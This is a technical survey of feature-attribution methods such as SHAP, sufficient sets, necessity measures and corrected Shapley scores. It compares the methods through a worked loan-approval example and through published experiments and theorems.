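Van Batenburg proves that the theorem holds once symmetry is restored as a condition. He also finds that the formula printed with the theorem has the wrong weights, so in one of his examples the scores add up to 1 instead of 2. These corrections do not change the Shapley value itself, and the dummy property still follows. A dummy feature makes zero contributions, just as it would in a model with a constant output. In the constant model, symmetry and local accuracy give every feature a score of 0. Consistency, applied in both directions, then requires the dummy feature to have the same score in the original model.

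The error does affect arguments that rely on the shorter list. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) considers Saabas values, an earlier method for decision trees whose scores also add up to the prediction minus its average. It concludes that they must violate consistency because they do not average over all orders. That doesn't follow, since van Batenburg's fixed order satisfies consistency without averaging. The conclusion can still be correct, because Saabas values follow the order of the splits in the tree, which can change when the model does.

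Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as the axioms require. In one task, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. In another, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. The Shapley value gives them $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT, another method for scoring features. The samples were small (30 people in the first task and 52 in the second), and the tasks suited the method because participants had to divide a total among its causes. A 2014 controlled experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko with 122 students was closer to practical use, and it suggested that feature contributions helped the students understand a model. The later experiment with SHAP and text reviews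 found no such benefit.

### What a high score does not guarantee

None of the axioms requires v to reach a threshold, so the highest-scoring features may not be sufficient for the predicted class. For the first loan applicant, the two highest-scoring features are income and either the guarantor or collateral. Fixing income and the guarantor gives v = 0.75, so the lender would reject a quarter of the applicants who share those two values.

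A high score also doesn't mean that changing the feature would change the outcome. Income scores highest for the first applicant, but the lender also accepts the second applicant, who differs only in her lack of income. Kumar and colleagues give a simpler case with the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the score for x is 2. That output is already the maximum, so any change in x would lower it, although this person might reasonably take the score to mean that a higher x would help.

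Kumar and colleagues' criticism of Shapley scores for models that multiply features is less convincing. If the features are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the product, regardless of its value. For example, if two features have values of 10 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each feature scores 2.5. Kumar and colleagues consider this uninformative for someone who wants to know which change in the data would alter the output most. They are right, but equal division is a reasonable way to explain why the output differs from its average. If either value is unknown, the expected output is 0, so the two features are equally necessary.

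Drawing on Tim Miller's review of social science research, Kumar and colleagues also argue that people who want an explanation usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley scores also involve a comparison, but with the average output, which may not be a possible outcome. In the loan example the average is 0.4375, while each applicant is either accepted or rejected. A rejected applicant probably wants to know how she differs from people the lender accepted, so a comparison with one of them would be more useful to her.

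People also select among causes, whereas the Shapley value averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be revealed. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was individually necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with dividing the credit among all three causes, but the conflict is smaller than they suggest. If each of the three conditions is present half the time, independently of the others, the temperature scores 0.458 and each mutation 0.083. The temperature therefore ranks first by a wide margin, though the scores do not show that it was necessary.

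The evidence on how people use the scores is more worrying. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP software but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In another study they cite, managers judged a model useful because its list of important features matched their expectations, and the data scientist explained away the features that didn't match. A third study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. A mathematically sound division can still give people false confidence if they have no clear question to answer with it, though these studies don't show that the scores are wrong.

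### Adding up scores over many cases

Auditors do have such questions, and additive scores are more useful to them than to a single applicant. Suppose a lender accepts 60% of applicants in one group and 40% in another. Each applicant's scores add up to the model's output for her minus a base value that is the same for everyone. The differences between the groups' average scores for each feature therefore add up to exactly 20 percentage points, and an auditor can see how much of the gap the scores attribute to income and how much to collateral. The auditor must compute the scores from the expected output e, because scores from v have the opposite sign for rejected applicants. Sufficient sets have no equivalent calculation. An auditor could count how often each feature appears in them, but the counts would not add up to the gap.

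Averaging can also give the scores a meaning that they lack for one person. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average a feature's scores over all instances that share a value of that feature, and plot the averages for each value to give an overview of the model. They prove that, when the features are independent, each average equals the average change in the output from setting the feature to that value. In the loan rule, the first applicant's own score of 0.153 has no such simple interpretation, but the scores for income average 0.1875 over all applicants with a steady income. This average is the difference between the acceptance rate for applicants with a steady income, 0.625, and the overall rate, 0.4375.

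A model can also treat two groups differently even if it accepts them at the same rate. It might favour one group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that the effects cancel. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, tests for this by training a second classifier to predict a protected attribute, such as gender, from the Shapley scores alone. If this classifier does better than chance, he concludes that the model treats the groups differently. The test needs a signed score for every feature, so it could not work with short lists that leave most features out. It is also strict. A lender that applied the same income rule to everyone could fail if incomes differed between the groups, because the income scores would then differ too. Ferrara accepts this kind of result, since his definition of equal treatment also excludes indirect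 dependence on group membership.

Such an audit still depends on the value function. The uniqueness theorem takes a value function as given and determines only how to divide its total. In 2009, Štrumbelj and Kononenko retrained the classifier without the missing features, and in 2010 they averaged over those features instead. Each method defines a different value function with its own unique Shapley values, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either. The same is true of the choice of distribution for the free features, including whether it should depend on the fixed ones.

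Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, mainly argue that no method for dividing a prediction among its features is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report the results. They sort the assumptions into five kinds. The two that matter most for Shapley scores are the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent, and the reference, which is what the prediction is compared with. The other three, which mainly concern other methods, are the path from the reference to the instance, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a neural network. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, which explanation is correct usually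 depends on which axioms one prefers.

To follow their advice, a lender that gave the first applicant her six scores would also have to tell her that they divide the probability of acceptance, that they are measured against a base value of 0.4375, and that the calculation treats all 64 combinations of features as equally likely. It should also say whether the scores are exact or estimated from a sample. If only one applicant in ten had a guarantor, her scores would differ, even though she and the lender's rule were the same.

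## The case for matching the method to the question, or building scores from sufficient sets

Many of the problems that Kumar and colleagues found with Shapley scores arose because people used them without a clear question in mind. Some researchers conclude that "importance" covers several different questions, and that a method can be judged only against the one it answers. Others would keep one score per feature but compute it from sufficient sets, so that it reflects what guarantees the class.

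### What a score of zero means

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort methods by how they define an irrelevant feature. They borrow the idea from statistics, where a null hypothesis specifies what it means for an effect to be absent. Suppose the lender's database has an extra column that copies the income entry, but the lender's rule never uses the copy. Whether income and its copy are relevant to the decision depends on the definition of irrelevance.

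| Kind of irrelevance | A feature is irrelevant if | Income | Copy of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | on its own, it has no statistical association with the outcome | relevant | relevant |
| Conditional | it carries no information about the outcome beyond the other features | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Risk-based | removing it doesn't worsen the best achievable prediction | irrelevant | irrelevant |
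| Functional | the model's output never depends on it | relevant | irrelevant |
| Causal | intervening to change it leaves the outcome as it was | relevant | irrelevant |

Income is irrelevant in the conditional sense because anyone who has the copy already knows income's value. An analyst who wants to store less data could therefore delete either column. But an applicant who asks whether her income matters to the lender wants the functional or causal answer, which is yes.

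Raskutti and colleagues then ask whether a zero score from a given method proves the kind of irrelevance that the method is meant to detect. It does for leave-one-covariate-out, which removes a feature and measures how much the best achievable error rises, but not for Shapley values. A Shapley value can be zero because the feature never contributes or because its positive and negative contributions cancel. The kind of irrelevance also depends on the value function, which could be based on the model's output, its prediction error or the effect of an intervention.

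A feature can also get a positive Shapley score when the prediction doesn't need it. In one example from Raskutti and colleagues, X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome. Once X3 is known, X1 adds nothing to the prediction, so an analyst could drop it. But X1 helps when X3 is missing, and a Shapley value based on prediction error includes those cases in its average, so X1 scores above zero. Raskutti and colleagues therefore advise against using such scores to test whether a feature can be dropped.

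They also compared methods on ten kinds of synthetic data, using the true relationship between features and outcome wherever a method allowed it, so most of the disagreement could not have come from a badly fitted model. One kind of data contained pairs of nearly identical features that both affected the output. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the predictions worsen, gave these features high scores. Leave-one-covariate-out gave both features in a pair low scores because each could replace the other. Both results are correct answers to different questions, so ranking one method above the other would be meaningless.

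None of the 14 methods in their classification produces sufficient sets, but the classification could include methods that do. In logic-based work, a feature is irrelevant if it appears in no subset-minimal sufficient set. For the second loan applicant, who has everything except a steady income, {2,3} is the only such set. Her credit records are therefore irrelevant in this sense, although the lender's rule uses them for other people.

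### Between sufficient and necessary

A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson et al., 2021) starts from causal versions of necessity and sufficiency, which are probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the cause would remove the outcome, in cases where both are present. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cause would produce the outcome, in cases where both are absent.

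In the loan rule, the lender accepts 20 of the 32 possible applicants with a steady income and would reject 12 of those 20 without it, so the probability of necessity for income is 0.6. It rejects 24 of the 32 without a steady income and would accept 12 of those 24 if they had one, so the probability of sufficiency is 0.5. For a single credit record, the two figures are about 0.35 and 0.29. These figures are averages over many people, but the first applicant, who has all six features in her favour, would still get the loan without a steady income.

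Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, define both ideas for a set of features in a single case. They use e(S), the average output with S fixed, and measure two gaps:

- The sufficiency gap is the distance between f(x) and e(S). It is zero if fixing S is enough to recover the model's output.
- The necessity gap is the distance between e(∅) and the average output when every feature outside S is fixed. It is zero if the other features, without S, leave the output at its overall average.

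They then combine the two as

α × (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) × (necessity gap),

where α is between 0 and 1, and look for the set with the smallest total within a maximum size. Setting α at 1 asks only for sufficiency, and setting it at 0 asks only for necessity. For the first loan applicant, the gaps are as follows.

| Set | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Total at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
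| {2,3} guarantor, collateral | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.28125 |
| {1,2} income, guarantor | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.28125 |
| {1,4} income, one record | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| {1,2,3} income, guarantor, collateral | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.09375 |

The guarantor and collateral guarantee acceptance, but so do her other four features, so the pair's necessity gap is as large as it can be here. If the explanation may have at most two features, this pair, {2,3}, is the best choice for any α above 0.5. Below 0.5, the best choice is income with either the guarantor or the collateral. At exactly 0.5, all three pairs tie.

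With three features allowed, {1,2,3} is best for every α below 1. It isn't subset-minimal, but it includes the income that {2,3} omits.

Bharti and colleagues found the same kind of omission in brain scans, using a neural network that detects bleeding. Sufficient sets highlighted one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, presumably because one or two are enough for the network to report bleeding. Necessary sets included at least part of every haemorrhage, since the network could still report bleeding if any remained visible. A radiologist checking whether the network had noticed all the bleeding would need necessary sets. Bharti and colleagues also tested four existing methods, including a version of SHAP, on 20 scans. Many of the methods found sufficient sets, but none found necessary ones. The sample was small, and their own method had an advantage because it searched directly for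 the properties they measured.

The scale also has a link to Shapley values. Suppose that S is one player and all the other features together are a second player. There are only two orders in which they can join, so the Shapley value of S is the average of its contribution when it joins first and its contribution when it joins last. For {2,3}, these are 0.5625 and 0, and the average is 0.28125. For {1,2,3}, they are 0.5625 and 0.375, and the average is 0.46875. A set contributes a lot when it joins first if its sufficiency gap is small, and a lot when it joins last if its necessity gap is small. Bharti and colleagues prove that this Shapley value is at least

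|f(x) − e(∅)| − (the combined gap).

The result holds in general only at α = 0.5, although they state it for any α. At α = 1, the formula would make the value of {2,3} at least 0.5625, which is twice its true value. The link is also looser than it may sound, because the result concerns the value of a whole group, not the sum of its members' SHAP scores, which is about 0.397 for {1,2,3}.

According to Bharti and colleagues, Watson and colleagues found a different link, which does concern single features. When the value function is the expected output, each term in a feature's Shapley value measures how sufficient the feature is in combination with one particular set of other features. A SHAP score would then average the answers to many questions about sufficiency, and few users have all of them in mind.

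### Who chooses the question

Matching the method to the question helps only if someone can say which question to ask. Raskutti and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They consider algorithmic fairness an unusually clear case, because each standard definition of fairness already specifies how a protected attribute such as gender must be irrelevant. Demographic parity, for example, requires marginal irrelevance, and counterfactual fairness requires causal irrelevance. In most scientific problems, they say, the actual work is finding the right definition. Bharti and colleagues offer no rule for choosing α and warn that the wrong choice could reinforce biases or hide the reasons for a prediction.

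A sensible rule would be to choose the method by what the person plans to do with the answer. An auditor checking that an acceptance was justified needs a sufficient set. An applicant who may lose her guarantor needs to know which features her approval requires, and an analyst deciding which data to stop collecting needs the risk-based answer. This rule works well for people with a definite plan, but an applicant who only asks why she got the loan doesn't have one, and hers is the question both methods are usually said to answer. If the lender chooses the method for her, it also decides whether the explanation mentions her income.

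Even a precise request, such as one for the necessary features, can leave a choice of definitions. Income and the guarantor are necessary as a contrastive reason, because the applicant would be rejected if she lost both. They are only partly necessary on Bharti and colleagues' measure, because she would still have a 75% chance of acceptance if both were merely unknown. Only the full set of six features has a necessity gap of zero, and it is useless as a short explanation.

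### Shapley values that reward only a guarantee

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva want to keep the Shapley formula but change the value function, because the usual one can give high scores to irrelevant features, meaning those that appear in no subset-minimal sufficient set. In their 2024 paper, they test several replacements, including the same-class probability v. Their tool sSHAP uses the ordinary SHAP software to estimate Shapley values from v. They tried SHAP and sSHAP on all 112 instances of six small decision trees with more than two classes. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and sSHAP never did. But they acknowledge that using v doesn't rule out such errors.

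A stricter value function gives a set the value 1 if the set is sufficient and 0 otherwise, so a set with v(S) = 0.99 gets no higher value than the empty set. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this function a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use only this function and call the results "corrected SHAP scores".

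These scores are simple to interpret. If we add features one at a time, exactly one of them turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. A feature's score is the share of orders in which it does this. The same calculation gives the Shapley–Shubik index in voting theory, which measures how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

For the first loan applicant, the guarantor completes a sufficient set if the collateral is already there and the income route isn't yet complete. This happens in 168 of the 720 orders, so the guarantor scores 7/30, or about 0.233. Collateral has the same score by symmetry. Income completes a set if at least two credit records are already there and the guarantor and collateral aren't both there. This also happens in 168 orders, so income scores 7/30 too. Each credit record scores 1/10.

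Income therefore ties with the guarantor and collateral under the corrected score, whereas it came first under ordinary SHAP. Ordinary SHAP counts partial increases in v, which the corrected score does not, and income contributes more to them. For example, income and one credit record already raise v to 0.8125.

For the second applicant, the guarantor and collateral score 1/2 each and everything else scores zero. Her credit records lose the small positive scores they had under ordinary SHAP, which is an improvement, but her missing income also goes from −0.153 to zero. Corrected scores are never negative, because adding a feature can't make a sufficient set insufficient. They therefore can't show her that anything counted against her, and showing this was one of the main reasons for scoring every feature.

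The scores also don't distinguish what guarantees a class from what could change it. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the scores stay the same if a set is instead worth 1 when changing its features could change the class, and 0 otherwise. If the guarantor completes a sufficient set when features are fixed in some order, it is also the feature whose release first makes rejection possible when they are freed in the reverse order. This equality would be unhelpful to someone who wants to treat the two questions separately, because a feature gets the same score for both.

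Létoffé and colleagues compared how corrected scores and ordinary SHAP rank features on 11 datasets. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top few features. The average agreement was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, below 0.45 on eight of the others, and almost zero on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two sets of scores have essentially no correlation, which goes too far given the iris result. Low agreement also doesn't show which ranking is better.

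nuSHAP also has a practical weakness. In these tests, it counted a set as sufficient if a sample of cases contained no exception. If few sampled cases share the instance's values on the set's features, the set can pass because there were almost no cases to test it against.

### Counting the sufficient sets

Formal feature attribution is simpler. It scores each feature by the share of subset-minimal sufficient sets that contain it. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) recommend it when a prediction has many such sets and it isn't clear which one to show. They say a user could be given a set of the smallest size, but the score reflects all of the sets.

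For the first loan applicant, the sets to count are {2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,4,6} and {1,5,6}. Income is in three of them, each credit record is in two, and the guarantor and collateral are each in one.

| Score | Income | Guarantor or collateral | One credit record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SHAP score | 7/30 | 7/30 | 1/10 |
| Formal feature attribution | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Both rows come from the same four sets, but they differ on whether the guarantor matters more than a credit record. Neither singles out {2,3}, the smallest set that guarantees the loan. The corrected scores rank income equal to features 2 and 3, and formal feature attribution ranks those two features last.

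Cuartas Granada and colleagues call formal feature attribution "unbiased". It is unbiased in that it doesn't favour any one sufficient set, but it therefore gives more weight to a route to acceptance that has many interchangeable versions. If the lender looked at ten credit records instead of three and still required two good ones, there would be 45 sets made of income and two records, and still only one made of the guarantor and collateral. The guarantor's share would fall from 1/4 to 1/46, or about 0.02, while each record would get about 0.2, even though a guarantor and collateral would still secure the loan. Corrected SHAP scores are more stable here, with about 0.17 for the guarantor and 0.02 for each record.

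The result also changes if we count subset-minimal contrastive reasons instead. There are eight of these, including income with the guarantor, and the guarantor with any two credit records. Income is in two of the eight, while every other feature is in four. Income therefore has the highest share when we count what is enough for acceptance and the lowest when we count what could lead to rejection, so anyone who uses this method still has to choose which of these to count.

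Shapley's axioms can't decide between such rules, because they take the value function as given. Formal feature attribution gives interchangeable features equal scores and irrelevant ones zero, but its scores have no fixed total. In the loan example they add up to 2.75, the average size of the four sets. Giving each set an equal share of a total of 1, and dividing that share equally among its members, would fix the total, but the guarantor would still score lower (1/8) than a credit record (1/6).

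Biradar and colleagues took an axiomatic approach to this problem in 2024. As Létoffé and colleagues describe it, they combined subset-minimal sufficient sets using several indices of voting power, though not the Shapley–Shubik index. To separate the two rules in the table, an axiom must specify whether adding interchangeable credit records should make the guarantor less important. A lender and an applicant could reasonably disagree about this, since more records make the income route easier without weakening the other route.

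### Scores without probabilities

Both kinds of score depend only on which sets are sufficient. This is an advantage if the guarantee covers every possible combination of features, because the lender then needs no assumptions about how common guarantors or good credit records are. Unlike ordinary SHAP scores, the scores in the table would stay the same if guarantors were rare.

The disadvantage is that an exception counts in full, however unlikely it is. In Subercaseaux and colleagues' thousand-feature model, feature 1 is almost sufficient by itself. But it completes a sufficient set only if at least 250 of the 999 small features come before it, which happens in three quarters of the orders. Its corrected score is therefore 0.75, and the small features share the remaining 0.25. Formal feature attribution gives feature 1 a score of 1 and each small feature about 0.25. Shapley values computed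 from v give feature 1 almost all of the increase in probability, which seems a much better description of why the model chose class 1.

One possible fix is to give a set the value 1 if it is δ-sufficient, so that a very high probability counts as much as a guarantee. With δ at 0.999999, feature 1 would then get the whole score in the thousand-feature model. In the loan rule with δ at 0.8, income would score 0.433, the guarantor and collateral 0.183 each, and each credit record 0.067. But the choice of δ is as arbitrary here as it was for choosing a single set, and it affects the scores. Income scores more than twice as much as the guarantor when δ is 0.8, but the two tie when δ is 0.95.

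## When the highest-scored features form a sufficient set, and when they do not

A SHAP user can make a short explanation by keeping only the k features with the highest scores. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, describe this as common practice. These features are not the best explanation of that size if another set of k features has a higher same-class probability v. A lender therefore cannot rely on computing the scores once and reading off the best two features, the best three, and so on.

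### Linear models with evenly drawn features

The shortcut works for Subercaseaux and colleagues' earlier linear classifier, with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, a threshold of 5 and the class 1 instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). They score each feature of a class 1 instance as its weight if the feature is present and minus its weight if it is absent. For class 0, the signs reverse. Feature 3 has a weight of −3 and is absent, so it scores 3. The table shows the features added in order of this score.

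| Feature added | Score | Shapley value of the weighted sum | Shapley value of v | v after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | | 1/4 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.344 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.318 | 7/8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.203 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.057 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.057 | 1 |

The Shapley values of the weighted sum are exactly half the scores. Feature 1, for example, adds 2.5 to the sum on average when it is free and 5 when it is fixed at 1. Fixing it therefore gains 2.5 regardless of which other features are fixed, so its average gain over all orders is also 2.5. The Shapley values of v take more work because a feature's effect on v depends on the other features, but they rank the features in the same order. The top two features, {1,3}, are also the best pair, with a v of 7/8. The next best of the ten pairs, {1,4}, has a v of 5/8.

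Subercaseaux and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that the highest-scored features form a sufficient set in every linear model whose binary features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. In these models, adding features in order of score never lowers v, and the top k features always give the highest v that any k features can reach. One can therefore find a smallest δ-sufficient set by adding features in this order until v reaches δ.

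The value v never falls, even though features 2 and 5 count against the class, because v is already 1 when only such features remain free. Fixing all five features gives v = 1, and freeing a feature that counts against the class cannot lower v.

The claim about the best k features depends on a swap. Suppose feature j has a higher score than feature i, and an explanation fixes i but leaves j free. In half of the random completions, the free feature matches the instance, so both features match whichever one is fixed. In the other half, only the fixed feature matches, and the one with the higher score moves the sum further towards the instance's class. Replacing i with j therefore never lowers v, and repeated swaps turn any set of k features into the top k.

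The same argument applies to the Shapley values of v. Feature j's Shapley value minus feature i's is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) over all sets S that contain neither feature. If replacing i with j never lowers v, none of these terms is negative, so j scores at least as high as i.

The swap requires both free features to match the instance equally often. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that the lemma also holds when every feature is present with the same probability, whatever its value. This is wrong because a feature that is absent from the instance then matches it at a different rate from one that is present. Suppose a second invented lender accepts anyone who has never defaulted and has a guarantor or collateral. This rule is a linear model with a threshold of 1 and weights of −2 for a default, 1 for a guarantor and 1 for collateral. An applicant with no default, a guarantor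 and collateral has scores of 2, 1 and 1 for these features.

Now suppose that 30% of people have defaulted, 30% have a guarantor and 30% have collateral, all independently. Fixing the clean record gives v = 0.51, the chance of having at least one of the other two. Fixing the guarantor gives v = 0.7, the chance of a clean record. The guarantor is the better one-feature explanation, although it has the lower score. Most people have a clean record anyway, so fixing it alone adds little. Ranking by the Shapley values of v leads to the same error, with 0.251 for the clean record and 0.196 for the guarantor.

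### Two features that complete each other

The shortcut still fails for the original loan rule, even though all 64 applicants are equally likely, because the rule is not linear. An applicant with only a guarantor and collateral gets the loan, and so does one with only an income and two credit records. If the first applicant trades collateral for the second's income, neither gets the loan. No set of weights could produce this, because the trade leaves the two applicants' combined total unchanged.

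For the first loan applicant, income has the highest Shapley value, and the guarantor and collateral tie for second place.

| Number of features | Highest-scoring features | Their v | Best v for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} income | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | {1,2} income, guarantor | 0.75 | 1, from {2,3} |
| 3 | {1,2,3} income, guarantor, collateral | 1 | 1 |

Four of the fifteen possible pairs exceed 0.75. One is the guarantor with collateral, and the other three combine income with a credit record.

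The reason is easiest to see when exactly one other feature is already fixed. Income then adds 0.281 to v if that feature is one of the three credit records, and 0.125 if it is the guarantor or collateral. The guarantor adds 0.375 if the other feature is collateral, 0.156 if it is a credit record and 0.125 if it is income. The guarantor's largest contribution is higher than any of income's, but it occurs only with collateral. Income makes its larger contribution with three of the five other features, so its average is higher, at 0.219 against 0.194. A Shapley value is an average of this kind, so it tends to be higher for a feature that is fairly useful in many sets than for one that is decisive in a few.

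Adding the scores doesn't help either. Income and the guarantor have a higher combined score (0.275) than the guarantor and collateral (0.244), but fixing the first pair raises v by only 0.3125, while fixing the second raises it by 0.5625. The scores divide the benefit of each combination among its members, so a pair's total doesn't show whether the pair contains a whole combination or only parts of several.

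A user who wants v of at least 0.95 can still find a sufficient set by going down the ranking to {1,2,3} and then applying greedy deletion, which drops income and leaves {2,3}. This method doesn't guarantee a smallest set, because a needed feature may be far down the ranking.

### Features that replace each other

Redundant features cause a different problem. For the rule "x1 or x2" and the instance (1, 1), fixing either feature alone guarantees class 1. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/8, because it raises v from 3/4 to 1 in the half of the orders where it comes first and adds nothing in the other half. A reader cannot tell from this score that either feature is sufficient by itself.

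The top-scored feature is still a best one-feature explanation here, but if we take the top two, one of them adds nothing. This matters when a different feature would have improved the explanation. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a guarantor and a bank account, and its form asks about the guarantor twice. One person in ten has a guarantor and, independently, four in five have an account. Applicants always give the same answer to both guarantor questions, and the two answers also match in every random draw.

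For an accepted applicant, the two guarantor answers score 0.39 each and the bank account scores 0.14. The top two features are the same fact twice, so v stays at 0.8. Replacing either copy with the bank account would raise v to 1. The copies split the credit for one fact, but that fact is so important that half its credit still exceeds the account's whole score. A search based on v would avoid picking both copies, because adding the second to the first does not raise v.

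### Experiments on top-ranked features

Amoukou and Brunel (2022), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, tested the shortcut on synthetic data with 100 features. Feature 5 acts as a switch. If it is zero or below, the outcome is X1 + X2, and if it is above zero, the outcome is X3 + X4. The other 95 features are noise. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and it fitted the data almost perfectly. They then used each method to look for the three features that matter in a given case, the switch and the active pair.

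Because the outcome is a number, Amoukou and Brunel replaced "same class" with "close to the original prediction". They then looked for the smallest sets of features that keep the prediction close with a probability of at least 0.9.

| Method | Share of the relevant features found | Share of the chosen features that were irrelevant | Squared error from using only the chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|
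| Sufficient sets | 99% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Top three by SHAP | 73% | 27% | 0.79 |
| Top three by LIME | 50% | 49% | 5.01 |

The test suits sufficient sets because it counts as relevant exactly the features that determine the outcome. But SHAP and LIME also had an advantage, because Amoukou and Brunel set them to return three features, while the sufficient-set method had to determine the number.

One of their results looks wrong. For 1,000 cases in which the switch was above zero, they report average absolute SHAP scores of about 1.5 for X1 and X2, the inactive pair, and 0.56 for X3 and X4, the active pair. They conclude that SHAP ranks the inactive pair higher, but the definition of the Shapley value implies the opposite. If the features are independent and average zero, X1 contributes half its value while the switch is free and nothing once the switch is fixed, so its score is a quarter of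 its value. X3 gets three quarters of its value. With the variance they used, the average absolute scores should be about 0.48 for the inactive pair and 1.44 for the active pair. The features in the experiment were correlated far too weakly to reverse this order, so the two pairs were probably swapped in the published table.

The lower recovery rate is still believable, because exact Shapley values also fail in individual cases. Suppose X1 = 4, X2 = 0, X3 = 1 and X4 = 3, with the switch above zero, so the outcome is 4. X4 scores 2.25, X1 scores 1, X3 scores 0.75, and X2 scores 0. The switch also scores 0, because the other branch would give 4 as well. The top three features therefore include X1, which the model ignores in this case, and omit the switch. Fixing only these three does not guarantee an outcome of 4, because the outcome varies with X2 when the switch is not above zero.

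The results on images are less clear. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti and colleagues rescaled the scores from four existing methods to run from 0 to 1 and kept every pixel above a cut-off. Two of the methods, GradientSHAP and h-Shap, estimate Shapley values. On the brain scans, many of these methods found small sufficient sets, but only when the cut-off was below 0.1. Whether a high-scoring set is sufficient can therefore depend on the cut-off, and the scores do not show which cut-off to use.

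They repeated the comparison on 100 photographs of smiling faces, using a smile-detection network. Many methods again found sufficient sets over a wide range of cut-offs, but only their own method found necessary sets. Their sufficient sets contained only the mouth. When they removed the mouth and had another model fill in the gap, it drew a smile each time, presumably because the rest of the face still suggested one. Their necessary sets also included the dimples and eyes. When all of these regions were removed and filled in, half of the new faces had no smile. A top-ranked set that passes the sufficiency test could therefore mislead a user who wants to know what the network relies on.

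*A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) compared the ranks that LIME and SHAP gave features in 101 test cases with measures of each feature's necessity and sufficiency. The data covered more than 200 sites where companies had drilled for oil or gas. Experts had graded each site on 35 attributes, and four classifiers predicted whether drilling would succeed. To measure a feature's necessity, Chowdhury and colleagues changed its value and counted how often the prediction changed. To measure sufficiency, they took sites with the opposite prediction, gave them the feature's value from a reference site, and counted how many switched to the reference site's class.

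They expected both sufficiency and necessity to fall as rank fell. For SHAP, sufficiency followed the ranking well in all four classifiers, but in two of them the features ranked second were more necessary on average than those ranked first. The same was true of LIME. These two failures are barely independent, because one classifier was naive Bayes and the other was a vote in which naive Bayes had five of the seven votes.

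The favourable result for sufficiency is also weak evidence about the top k features as a set, because Chowdhury and colleagues tested one feature at a time. The loan rule would pass their test. It rejects 36 of the 64 possible applicants. Giving all 36 a steady income would get 12 of them accepted, and so would giving them all a guarantor or giving them all collateral. Giving them all a good credit record would get 6 accepted. No feature gets more applicants accepted than a feature SHAP ranks above it, yet the top two features reach only 0.75 when a different pair reaches 1.

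### What a score implies about changed inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score is not safe evidence that more of the feature would raise the output, although people often read it that way. The result applies to SHAP and to every other method with two properties. The scores add up to the prediction minus its average, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

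As in Kumar and colleagues' example, one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose two models judge applicants by income alone. Both give a particular applicant 0.6 and average 0.5 over all applicants, so both give her income a score of 0.1. But near her income, the first model's output rises with income and the second's falls. The score depends on each model's average over everyone, including people who earn far more or less than she does, so she can't tell from it whether a raise would help.

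Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when one feature changes slightly, such as "rising" and "falling". For any two descriptions and any score, there is a model that fits the first and another that fits the second, and the feature has that score in both. The user's guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two descriptions therefore add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

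The theorem applies only when the feature has a range of values, not just two, and the models under consideration are flexible enough to behave one way near the instance and another way far from it. Neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and SHAP recovers the behaviour of linear models correctly. The theorem is also about the worst case, so it doesn't show whether the scores are usually helpful.

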